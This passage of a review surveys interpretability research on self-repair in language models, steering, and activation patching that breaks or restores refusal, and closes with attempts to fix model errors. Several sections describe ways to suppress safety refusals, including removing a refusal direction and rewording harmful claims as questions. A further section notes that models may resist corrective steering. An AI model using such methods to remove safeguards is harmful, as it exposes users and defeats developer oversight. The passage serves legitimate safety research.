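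The top answer's logit usually fell by less than the removed layer's direct effect, even though removing a layer also deprives later layers of its output. When the researchers ablated an important attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late feed-forward layers that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the lost direct effect. The model compensated in this way despite having trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Some researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate from dropout.

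In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied the effect of removing single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and very noisy. For the same head, it could be absent on one token and exceed the head's lost contribution on another.

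Part of it comes from the rescaling step that transformers apply before computing logits. The model divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the stream's length. Call this number *S* before the ablation and *S*′ after it. If nothing else responds, the change in the right token's logit is

(*S*/*S*′ − 1) × old logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct effect.

Removing a helpful head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by less and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the old logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30 and the loss of the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough figure. But rescaling does little to protect the behaviour itself, because the same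 factor multiplies every other token's logit and so, on its own, has practically no effect on which token has the highest logit.

The other mechanism is called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds *x* to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, which leaves 0.3*x*. Without the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by 0.3*x* instead of *x*. The 0.7*x* difference counts as self-repair, although no other component has taken over the head's job. A few neurons often account for much of this effect, but they differ from prompt to prompt.

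Rushing and Nanda also consider whether some heads are real backups for others. If several heads can do the same job, the earliest one may do it and leave a signal that the job is finished. Removing that head would also remove the signal, so a later head would do the job instead. When they fed some heads' output back into those heads' input, the output weakened, which fits this idea. But other heads seem to have no backup, and ablation puts a network into states it never met in training, so some self-repair may be a side effect of the experiment.

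### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much apparent self-repair is a balance that exists before any ablation. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carried a little over half of the verdict. They then varied the signal in those neurons gradually, instead of only deleting it.

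Their scale uses a pair of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single detail. Suppose the core neuron has the value 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. For the true statement, a value of 5 is a dose of +1, the normal state. The midpoint, 3, is a dose of 0, where the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements. A value of 1 is a dose of −1, which reverses the signal. In general, setting the neuron to *v* gives the dose

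*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*)/*Δ*,

where *m* is the midpoint and *Δ* is the value on the other statement minus the value on this one.

Setting the neuron to zero, a common form of ablation, therefore gives a dose of −1.5 in this example, which removes the signal and pushes the neuron past its value for the false statement. If the two values were 5 and 4, zero would be a dose of −9. The same ablation can thus be moderate on one prompt and extreme on another, which may be one reason self-repair looks so noisy. Replacing the neuron's value with its average gives a dose near 0 overall, but the dose can be far from 0 for individual pairs.

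If some later neuron were a backup that switches on after a failure, its contribution should stay flat as the dose falls and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues mostly found a straight line instead:

contribution = own part + *γ* × *λ*.

Here *γ* is a fixed number for each later component. When it is negative, the component opposes the core neurons in the undamaged model, and opposes them less as their signal weakens. The researchers call such a component a counterweight. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at the doses in between fairly well. The network's weights roughly indicated how steep each line would be, without any ablation.

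If this holds generally, it changes what self-repair implies about breaking and repairing. A counterweight reduces the loss from removing the core signal and the gain from restoring it by the same amount, so it makes both harder without favouring either. A real backup favours repair, as an OR gate does.

The evidence for the dose account is narrower than its title suggests. The main experiments cover one task, measured at one token, and the researchers chose components whose weights already linked them to words about truth and falsity. The line also flattens beyond a dose of −1, and zeroing a neuron can easily produce a dose in that range. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 small's circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John also followed a line, and all seven were counterweights. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked for it. This doesn't directly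 contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of about 30%, because they measured the share of a head's direct effect on ordinary text. The account seems a good explanation for anti-erasure, but it's less clear that it covers every case in which a later attention layer starts contributing more.

### Recovering from corrupted inputs

Models can also recover when the damage is in the prompt rather than the network. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* trained small transformers without feed-forward blocks to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. When between 10% and 90% of the numbers were corrupted, the models often still gave the right continuation, even though they had seen only intact sequences in training.

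To trace the recovery, the researchers copied clean activations into the corrupted run, one position at a time. At the first layer, this had about 20 times as much effect at a corrupted position as at an uncorrupted one. A few layers later the uncorrupted positions mattered more, and by the end almost all the effect was at the position where the model produces its answer. Switching off all eight heads in one layer made little difference on average, so the recovery doesn't depend on a single layer's heads. Five larger language models showed a similar shift on questions with replaced or misspelled words.

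This kind of recovery probably depends a lot on repetition in the input. The model can infer the rule of a regular sequence from any few intact numbers, so it can still work out the answer. A network that has lost the heads it needs for telling a story may not be able to get the missing information from elsewhere in the input.

Further training made recovery much more reliable. Before fine-tuning, the small model's accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of the numbers were corrupted. After fine-tuning on moderately corrupted sequences, it fell that far only when 90% were corrupted, and accuracy on clean sequences didn't measurably suffer. The fine-tuning repaired failures caused by corrupted inputs rather than by changes to the network, and it needed training examples instead of saved activations. However, the task was simple and the right answers were easy to generate in bulk.

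### Recovering from steering in mid-answer

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, tested whether models could recover while the interference continued. They asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards an unrelated concept at every token. They set the steering strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. Another language model scored the attempts and looked for explicit restarts, such as "wait, that's not right".

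In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while the steering pushed it towards body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Its score rose from 0 to 75, although the new answer included a stray reference to a law of optics.

Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1%. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it drifted off-topic raised its rate of successful recovery to 14.8%. The method misses any recovery that happens without an explicit restart, so the true rates could be higher.

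The restart seems to depend largely on the text already in the response. When the researchers gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. With steering, the model corrected itself in only 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those corrections succeeded. But the text alone doesn't explain why the steered model stays on topic after restarting. Its answers improved about twice as much after a natural correction as when the researchers supplied an on-topic opening of the same length and kept steering.

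McKenzie and colleagues also identified 26 internal features associated with self-correction. Setting them to zero lowered the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, so the features contribute, but most of the recovery remained without them. Adding the ability was harder than weakening it. Fine-tuning a smaller model on examples of self-correction taught it the phrases and made it restart more often, but the restarts were no more likely to bring it back to the question.

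This resistance may be useful when an attacker steers the model. But it could equally hinder a developer who steers the model to repair its behaviour, because the model has no mechanism for distinguishing an attack from a correction.

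## Releasing a withheld answer and restoring a refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have tried changing a model's activations both to break this behaviour, so that the model answers, and to restore it. Early results made the two seem equally easy.

### One direction for refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared average activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 openly available chat models. In each model, they found a single direction that strongly influenced refusal. Weakening it made the model refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

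So inducing refusal was easy from the start, and by one measure easier than removing it, since adding the direction at a single layer was enough, while removing refusal took changes throughout the network. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a similar imbalance in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. A displacement that ended 20–70% of refusals restored nearly all the missing ones when reversed. Both moves had the same length, so the difference probably comes from how far the prompts started from the point where refusal begins. The harmful prompts that the models had wrongly answered lay between the harmful and harmless clusters, perhaps already close to that point.

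Steering in both directions also seems to use the same parts of the network. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, steered three models towards refusal on harmless prompts and away from it on harmful ones. Between 8% and 11% of the connections they examined were enough to carry about 85% of the effect, averaged over the two directions.

A model that refuses everything also passes a test for refusal. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), amplifying refusal on every prompt raised one model's refusals of benign requests from 11% to 63% or 99%, depending on where the researchers intervened. They then added a detector that turned on the amplification only for harmful prompts. The attack success rate fell from 31.7% to 5% or less, and refusals of benign requests stayed at 3%. Refusing the right requests took both a single direction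 that produced refusals and a way to tell the requests apart.

### Patching a withheld answer

*Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* tests whether refusal works like a switch by patching in both directions between answering and refusing runs. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B harmless questions with two options, A and B. For each question, one prompt told the model to answer with exactly A or B, and another told it to withhold the answer for safety reasons and output exactly "REFUSE".

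The model still represents the answer while refusing. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, identified the correct option with perfect accuracy from activations recorded while the model refused.

The researchers then patched the residual stream at one or more positions at the end of the prompt, copying from the answering run to release the answer or from the refusing run to restore the refusal. They measured the result in two ways. The readout records how often the correct letter, A or B, has the higher logit at the final position. The other measure uses the text the model then writes, which counts as an answer if it begins with the correct letter and as a refusal if it contains a marker such as "refuse", "cannot" or "sorry".

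Copying only the last position from the answering run brought the readout to 1.00 at layers 16 to 26. The reverse patch gave 0.50 and produced no refusals. The researchers therefore widened the patch, with these results for the written text:

| Positions copied | Releasing the answer: correct answers | Releasing the answer: refusals remaining | Restoring the refusal: correct answers remaining | Restoring the refusal: refusals |
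|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last one | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Last two | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Last three | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.84 |

All the figures are for layer 16 except those for the one-position release, which are for layers 22 and 26, where it worked best. The paper concludes that releasing an answer is a local operation, while restoring a refusal requires changes across several positions.

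With three positions patched at layer 16, only copying the full state released the withheld answer or restored the refusal. Copying any single head's output, all the attention output or all the feed-forward output changed nothing in either direction.

### Whether 0.50 is a failure

The readout has only two options, so guessing would score 0.50, which is also the refusing run's score before patching. The reverse patch lowered the answering run's score from 1.00 to 0.50, so the model no longer favoured the correct letter. Each patch gave the receiving run the readout of the run it came from, so both succeeded completely on this measure. The gap between 1.00 and 0.50 is therefore not evidence of asymmetry, although the paper counts it as such.

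Patching one position can also stop the model from answering. In the written text, the one-position reverse patch at layer 26 reduced the share of correct answers from 1.00 to 0.00, although the model wrote no refusals in their place. Answering is therefore about as easy to break as to repair in this experiment, and only refusal is harder to restore than to break.

Even for refusal, the contrast between one position and three is weaker than it looks. The one-position release produced the correct letter every time, but half of the outputs also contained a refusal marker. Releasing the answer without any refusal took three positions, as did the best restoration. With two positions at layer 16, restoring the refusal worked better than releasing the answer, which produced the correct letter in only half of the outputs, no better than choosing a letter at random.

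At later layers, restoring the refusal is still harder than releasing the answer. At layer 22, copying three positions released the answer cleanly every time but restored the refusal in only 17% of cases. Widening the patch doesn't reliably help. Adding a fourth position at layer 16 undid the whole repair, returning the rate of correct answers to 1.00 and the refusal rate to 0.00. The researchers describe this as interference between positions and have no explanation for it.

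For some other models, the paper reports a reverse-patch score of 0.00, which is harder to interpret. If the score is the share of correct choices, the patched models always preferred the wrong letter. If it is the share of choices that flipped, the patch never changed which letter scored higher. The paper treats the result as a failure to suppress the answer, which is consistent only with the second reading. If that reading is right, these models are better evidence of asymmetry than Qwen2.5-7B is.

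### A letter against a refusal

Releasing an answer requires only one token, the letter, while restoring a refusal requires a particular kind of text that may run over several tokens. The patch changes only a few positions in the prompt, and the model continues to read the rest as it writes. In the answering run, the rest of the prompt contains a request for A or B and doesn't mention refusing. In the refusing run, the prompt still contains the question and both options, which is all the model needs to answer.

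The answering prompt may also discourage refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) studied multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused when the answer options were left out, an instruction to reply with a single letter lowered the probability that the reply would open with a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. The effect may not fully carry over to *Broken Symmetry*, where the questions are harmless and the model refuses because it is instructed to, but the reverse patch in that paper also has to overcome an instruction of this kind.

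The researchers tried to rule out such explanations with a control in which the second prompt told the model to give the wrong letter instead of refusing. One-position patches then worked in both directions, with a readout of 1.00 each way, and the written answers switched too. In Llama-3.1-8B, the control results were nearly symmetric. They conclude that the asymmetry is specific to refusal. However, the control replaces the refusal with a single letter that the answering prompt also allows, so the asymmetry could come from either the meaning of refusal or the form of the output.

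Another control asked for a sentence beginning with A or B. Copying from the wrong-letter run reproduced its exact sentence every time, while copying from the correct-letter run did so in only 17% of cases. A patch can therefore bring back a longer prescribed output, so length alone can't explain why refusal is hard to restore. But both prompts in this control asked for a sentence, so the unpatched part of the prompt supported the continuation. A refusal lacks that support when the prompt tells the model to write A or B.

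The paper also reports prompts in which the model was told to output "PASS", "NONE" or "SKIP" instead of an answer. Patching one position released the correct answer with all of these prompts, but the paper gives no result for the reverse patch. If restoring "SKIP" in the answering run were as hard as restoring "REFUSE", the difficulty would have little to do with refusal.

### Longer answers and other models

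A check on free-form text avoids the single-letter problem. The researchers took requests for speeches, discussion threads and blog posts, and kept 66 cases in which the model reliably answered one version and refused the other. At layer 16, patching released an answer in 64% of cases and restored refusal in 45%. The gap was much larger at later layers, with 62% against 2% at layer 22 and 59% against 0% at layer 26.

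The location of the patch may help explain this pattern. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) reports that the model builds a refusal most actively just after a key word in the request, before the end of the prompt. If so, patching the last few positions at a late layer may come too late to change much of what the model uses to build a refusal.

The researchers also tested whether one direction could replace the full patch. They averaged the difference between the refusing and answering states over 256 pairs. The direction of this average accounted for 84% to 89% of the squared length of the differences, so the pairs differed in nearly the same way. Adding half the average difference at layer 16 stopped all correct answers, but refusals reached 84% only at twice the average difference. At the best setting, removing the direction ended all refusals and released all the answers, though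 increasing the strength didn't steadily improve the result.

Results in other models varied:

| Model | Answers released by one position | Refusals restored by one position | Refusals from adding the mean direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.00 | most cases, at double strength |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.17 | strong at one layer |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 | 0.00 | strong at one layer |
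| Gemma-4 (two sizes) | 1.00 | 0.00 | none |
| Qwen2.5-14B and 32B | 0.00 | 0.00 | none |

The differences between model families in the last column have some independent support. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found that adding refusal directions worked best in a Llama model, moderately well in a Qwen model and least well in a Gemma model.

In the 14B and 32B models, the mean direction accounted for 72% to 91% of the squared length, but neither adding nor removing it changed what the models wrote. A direction can therefore describe the difference between two behaviours very well without controlling either. The test is not very strong, though, because copying the whole state at one position didn't change the text either. In the 32B model, patches at the layers first tested didn't affect even the readout, and only patches from layer 40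 onwards did. Any asymmetry in these two models is confined to the readout, since their written answers were equally hard to change in both directions.

The researchers call the A/B task deliberately idealised and acknowledge that an answer is a choice between two labels, while a refusal can be a prescribed output. They developed the prompts and chose the layers on Qwen2.5-7B, so differences in other models may partly reflect the method. They suggest that safety training spreads a refusal policy across many positions while leaving local answers largely intact, but they haven't tested this by comparing models before and after different kinds of training.

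### Refusals of different kinds

An instructed refusal of a harmless question may work differently from a trained refusal of a harmful one. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, using one to five directions, in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. One direction was enough to both induce and suppress trained refusals, but even five did not reliably control instructed ones.

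In Llama, adding directions worked better up to about three of them, but removing them was ineffective in every setting. In Qwen, removing them did affect instructed refusals, but it also made many responses incoherent. Wang and colleagues therefore found the kind of refusal closest to the one in *Broken Symmetry* harder to break than to induce. However, they removed general directions computed from other examples, whereas *Broken Symmetry* copied the full state for the same question, which contains the answer.

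*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports that removing a direction derived from safety refusals still left models refusing 30% to 50% of the requests they had declined for other reasons, such as the request being incomplete or its answer being impossible to determine. Results for one kind of refusal therefore may not apply to another.

### A question followed by "Yes"

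Rewording a message can also weaken refusal without changing the network. Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026), in *Question, Then Affirm*, gave the open model Qwen3.5-VL-27B 108 harmful claims in three forms: a direct statement, a question, and the question followed by "Yes". The third form endorses the claim, as the statement does, so a model that responded to the complete message should refuse both at similar rates. The model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the questions followed by "Yes".

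In 13 cases, the model refused the statement but neither of the other forms. Xu and colleagues used the statement as the intact state and tried to restore refusal for the question-with-"Yes" form. At layer 52 of 64, they added the difference between the two prompts' activations over the last 21 positions, which is the same as copying in the statement's activations. This restored refusal in 12 of the 13 cases.

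The researchers then split the difference into two perpendicular parts. One part lay along the line between the question and the statement, and adding it alone restored refusal in 11 cases. Adding the other part or random directions restored none. The first part restored refusal in only 1 case after they removed its component along a refusal direction computed from other prompts.

The result depended heavily on the starting point. Adding the same successful part to the plain question restored refusal in none of the 13 cases. The plain question starts lower along the refusal direction, so Xu and colleagues added enough of that direction to make up the difference. Refusal then returned in 11 cases, compared with 1 for a random direction of equal size.

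These results fit the earlier margin calculations. In a separate set of 105 samples, the question usually moved the activations lower along the refusal direction, and "Yes" recovered 63% of the loss. A shift large enough to restore the refusal after "Yes" may therefore be too small to restore it after the question alone. The repair works once the activations have moved far enough, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusals can't be reassembled from outside the model.

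Breaking the refusal required a similarly wide patch. In a test on 14 other cases, copying activations from the question into the statement at the last 22 positions ended every refusal. Copying only the final position worked in 4 or 5 of the 7 cases the researchers tried. They didn't run the matching one-position repair on complete refusals, but copying back the last two positions made the response start with the refusal's first token in 12 of the 13 original cases. At least the opening of a refusal can therefore depend on activations at just a few positions.

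Xu and colleagues also tried a repair that doesn't need a matching statement. They averaged the difference over the 13 cases and added it to new prompts. This restored refusal in 11 of 15 new cases, while random directions restored it in at most 2. It also made the model refuse 2 of 26 benign prompts. This is much closer to a usable repair than copying a known intact state, though the researchers chose cases that showed the failure and tested only one model.

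### Where zero lies

Part of the apparent asymmetry could come from how researchers remove a direction. When they set an activation's component along that direction to zero, they assume that zero means the behaviour is absent. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, argue that this assumption is often wrong, because normal activations can lie far from zero even when the model isn't refusing. In their account, refusal is an affine function, which is a linear function plus a constant, and the constant provides the reference point for "no refusal".

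Let *a* be the average position along the refusal direction on harmless requests, and *b* the average on harmful ones. The affine method replaces the current position with

*a* + *s*(*b* − *a*),

where *s* is the chosen level of refusal. A setting of 0 gives the usual position for harmless requests, and a setting of 1 gives the usual position for harmful ones, whatever the prompt.

Suppose the average component is 4 for harmless requests (*a*) and 10 for harmful ones (*b*). Setting a typical harmful request's component to zero moves it 10 units, which is 4 units past the harmless average. Adding the difference between the averages moves a typical harmless request only 6 units, exactly to the harmful average. If *a* is −4 and *b* is 2, addition still moves the harmless request 6 units, but zeroing moves the harmful request only 2 units and leaves it two thirds of the way from the harmless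 average towards refusal. Removal can therefore look stronger or weaker than addition depending only on where zero lies relative to the two averages.

Marshall and colleagues tested their method on ten models. In one, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, zeroing the direction produced strings of numbers and fragments, while moving to the reference point produced coherent text. Zeroing may therefore have made some repairs look more destructive than they needed to be. The aphasia study also zeroed directions, so using a reference point might have reduced the garbling there, though nobody has tested this.

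If refusal is affine, inducing and suppressing it are the same operation with different values of *s*, and should need equally strong settings. In Llama 3 8B, the best control came at about −0.5 and 1.5, so the method had to overshoot by the same amount at each end. This supports symmetry for trained refusals, although the method did not fully control some other models.

A poor choice of zero can't explain the results for withheld answers in Qwen2.5-7B, because the researchers measured the difference between the answering and refusing states directly. Adding the average difference to an answering state should bring it, on average, to the refusing state, so a setting of 1 should be enough. But the researchers needed a setting of 2 to get refusals in 84% of cases, while 0.5 was enough to stop the answers.

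This might be because *Broken Symmetry* changed activations only at selected positions near the end of the prompt, whereas Marshall and colleagues changed them at every token. A model can give a letter in one step, but the intervention may need to continue while it writes a refusal. Applying the affine method at every token in the A/B task would help show whether restoring these refusals is hard in itself or just requires an intervention that lasts as long as the refusal.

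## Correcting a model's own errors from the inside

Researchers could restore refusals because they could copy activations from runs in which the model refused. They have no such runs for errors the model makes on its own. They also have to work out which answers are wrong, because a correction applied to every case can make right answers wrong. A fair test therefore counts both the errors a method corrects and the errors it introduces.

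### Missed hazards in clinical messages

*Interpretability without actionability* gave two models 400 short clinical messages, of which 144 described a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The models replied in free text, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a listed phrase such as "call 911" or "urgent care". Qwen2.5-7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%). Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, detected 51.

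A linear probe trained on Qwen's activations separated hazards from benign messages with an AUROC of 98.2%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen benign message, so guessing would give 50% and perfect separation 100%. The paper subtracts the 45% detection rate from the AUROC to get a gap of 53 points, but the two numbers measure different things. On the same measure, the probe classified 96% of all 400 messages correctly, compared with 70% for the model's answers.

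The researchers then tried to close the gap by changing activations:

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Autoencoder features raised | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 0 |
| Patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
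| Steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

The first two rows are for Steerling and cover only messages written by a physician. The rest are for Qwen. "Patching" here means adding the difference between the average activations on detected and missed hazards at one layer, rather than copying activations from a clean run. The researchers' steering method did almost the same thing one layer later.

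Strong steering fixed more errors than it introduced. The improvement probably reflects a real effect, because it grew with steering strength, while steering in a random direction at strength 5 did harm. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10. Strong steering still left 60 of the 79 misses uncorrected.

The changes in Steerling's answers may come mostly from random sampling rather than from adjusting its concepts. The hazard concepts worked best switched off, which is the opposite of what a targeted repair should need. Steerling's original answers also involved random sampling, so asking again could change them without any intervention. It had caught 47 of the hazards in this set (36%) and missed 85. If each new answer were an independent draw with a 36% chance of success, a second round would correct about 30 of the misses and lose about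 30 of the detections. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and lost 29. Answers to the same message are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true effect of asking again is probably smaller, but the study doesn't report a repeat run without intervention to measure it.

The autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features. The researchers trained it on only about 63,000 tokens, all from the study's own messages, then raised the 20 features most strongly associated with hazards. No output changed, even when they doubled the features or raised random ones instead. They suggest that later layers compensated, but the edit may never have taken effect, since even small changes inside a model usually alter some long answers.

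### How much the triage scores can show

The patching and steering results have a similar problem with their baseline. The split into 79 misses and 65 detections comes from sampled answers, but in the steered runs the model always chose the highest-scoring token. The paper gives no counts for unsteered answers decoded the same way. At strength 1, both targeted directions and the random one corrected as many answers as they spoiled, and the change in decoding alone could produce roughly that result.

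The scoring also leaves out false alarms on benign messages, which are the main risk because these directions push the model towards reporting hazards. A model that flagged every message would correct all 79 misses and lose none of the 65 detections. The paper gives no false-alarm counts for the steered runs, and where hazards are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than corrections.

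About 40 of Qwen's 79 misses may have been adequate answers. When the researchers used a broader list of phrases, detections rose from 65 to 105, because the model often gave advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the first list didn't cover. Some of the corrections may therefore have been changes of wording. The researchers argue that this affects steered and unsteered runs equally. If so, it wouldn't bias a comparison between methods, but we still don't know how many real errors steering fixed.

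The probe's score also has a weakness, because it may reflect the vocabulary and style of the messages more than any judgement the model had reached. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign messages came from real patient encounters. A rule that labelled every physician-written message a hazard would be right 80% of the time and have an AUROC of about 83%. The probe also scored 96% at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing. If the probe was mostly detecting wording and style, there was less hidden knowledge for steering to release.

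### Why a good detector can be a poor lever

Even when a probe reads a signal accurately, its direction may not be the best one to push along. Suppose a network stores a hazard signal plus some noise in one number, and the same noise alone in a second number. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best probe has the direction (1, −1). But hazards and benign messages differ on average only in the first number, so turning the representation of one into that of the other requires pushing along (1, 0). Pushing along the probe's direction also changes the second number, which contains only noise.

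Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three models by moving gradually from a probe-like direction to the difference between averages. They matched the pushes by how much each disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text. The best probe for truthfulness shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between averages did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well. This mismatch can't directly explain the triage results, because those researchers already steered with a difference between averages.

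Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied errors that the model was clearly able to avoid. Llama-3.1-8B answered medical exam questions ten times each, and Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if the model got the same question right in at least six of its attempts. A probe distinguished overthinking errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, only modestly better than the 66.7% achieved by always guessing the more common kind.

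None of 29 steering set-ups reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions. Steering wasn't too weak to matter, since it changed between 38% and 56% of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined most closely. Other methods gave mixed results:

| Method | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the overthinking direction | 131 | 177 |
| Asking the model to criticise and revise its answer | 133 | 208 |
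| A small trained network that adjusts each activation | 140 | 104 |

The trained network's adjustment depends on the activation it receives, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector every time. That may be why the trained network produced a net gain, though only of 2.8 percentage points. A majority vote over ten attempts gained 7.4 points without changing the activations, but it used ten times as much compute.

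Liu's results suggest that timing is one reason steering failed. At the end of the prompt, the probe identified overthinking only 54.4% of the time, against 50% for chance. Most of the signal appeared while the model was writing its answer, by which point the reasoning may already have gone wrong.

The other reason is that the overthinking direction overlaps with the general difference between right and wrong answers. Liu found that only about 12% of the overthinking direction was distinct from that difference, compared with 99.9% for refusal, which Liu could steer successfully in the same model. Pushing along the shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Steering away from these errors may therefore also disturb the computation that produces right answers, while refusal can change more independently. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of two directions.

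Outside medicine, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) also reports that probes could read information about correctness in six code-writing models, but steering gave no reliable improvement.

### Getting a model to say it doesn't know

A repair is easier if admitting ignorance counts as success. Sadeghi and Becker asked three models 4,000 factual questions and steered them towards "unknown". They called a wrong answer uncertain if the model repeated it in at most two of five further attempts, and confident if it repeated it in at least four, provided none of the attempts was right. Steering raised the share of uncertain errors that became abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models, but raised the share for confident errors by only 5, 4 and 2 points. Abstentions also replaced between 1% and 7% of correct answers, a fairly small loss.

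The same push rarely produced the right answer, even on questions the model had answered correctly in another attempt. It corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of those errors, compared with 6%, 6% and 9% for a random direction. This isn't surprising, since the direction was meant to produce abstention, but it illustrates why the target matters, because the correct answer changes from question to question, unlike "I don't know".

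Steering had little effect on confident errors, which are the ones a user is least likely to notice. A probe can still help without steering. When Liu let the model answer only the 60% of exam questions that a probe rated most reliable, accuracy on those questions was 5.5 points higher than on the full set.

### When a nearly identical question works

For some natural failures, a nearly identical problem that the model answers correctly can serve as a close substitute for a clean run. *Fragile Reasoning* took 677 school maths problems and changed the characters' names or the format of the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". Between 29% and 45% of these changes, depending on the model, turned a right answer into a wrong one.

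For 60 failures per model, the researchers patched activations from the original problem into the reworded one, one layer at a time. Llama-3-8B was the only model in which this often worked. They call Llama's failures localised, because patching a single layer could fix them, and describe the other models' failures as spread across the network.

They then tried repairs that don't need a correct run of the same problem:

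| Model | Recovered by patching | Fixed by steering | Fixed by fine-tuning a few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 71.7% | 12.2% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0% | 5.2% | 4.9% |

An attempt to edit Qwen's weights directly caused a net loss of 2 answers out of 180, and most of the output was malformed.

Llama's 71.7% recovery with patching is much higher than its 12.2% with steering because the original problem's activations can contain the answer to that problem. The steering direction was an average over 100 problems. Averaging keeps what the failures have in common but largely cancels the part specific to each answer, which may be 18 for one problem and 240 for another. Patching could also succeed at a different layer for each problem, while a usable repair has to fix its layers in advance. High recovery by patching shows that placing a correct state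 at one layer can restore the correct answer, but it doesn't provide a way to compute that state for a new problem.

The researchers argue that patching results predict how hard a failure is to repair. Llama fits this claim, but Qwen doesn't fit it well, because patching never worked in Qwen, yet steering worked slightly better there than in Mistral. With three models, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

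The researchers also tried zeroing whole attention or feed-forward blocks instead of copying activations in. For 29 of Qwen's 60 failures, zeroing the feed-forward block in at least one layer corrected the answer, whereas copying in the original activations had corrected none. But this test allowed 28 attempts per problem, and on average only about 2 of them worked. Zeroing a feed-forward block chosen at random would thus correct roughly 8% of the failures, about as many as steering did. In Llama, zeroing a random attention block would correct about 18%, more than either targeted repair. The comparison is rough, because the two kinds of test used different sets of problems and may not have been equally strict. Still, it suggests that many of these wrong answers were close to flipping, and that some of the targeted repairs may have worked simply by disturbing them.

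### Skills that work alone but not together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studies failures in which every part works separately. The researchers trained small blocks of 20 input vectors, each of which made an otherwise unchanged model perform one operation, such as shifting a string of digits left or swapping neighbouring digits. When they used two blocks in a single call, average accuracy was at most 7.6%. When they ran the model twice, once per operation, accuracy was 88% to 100%.

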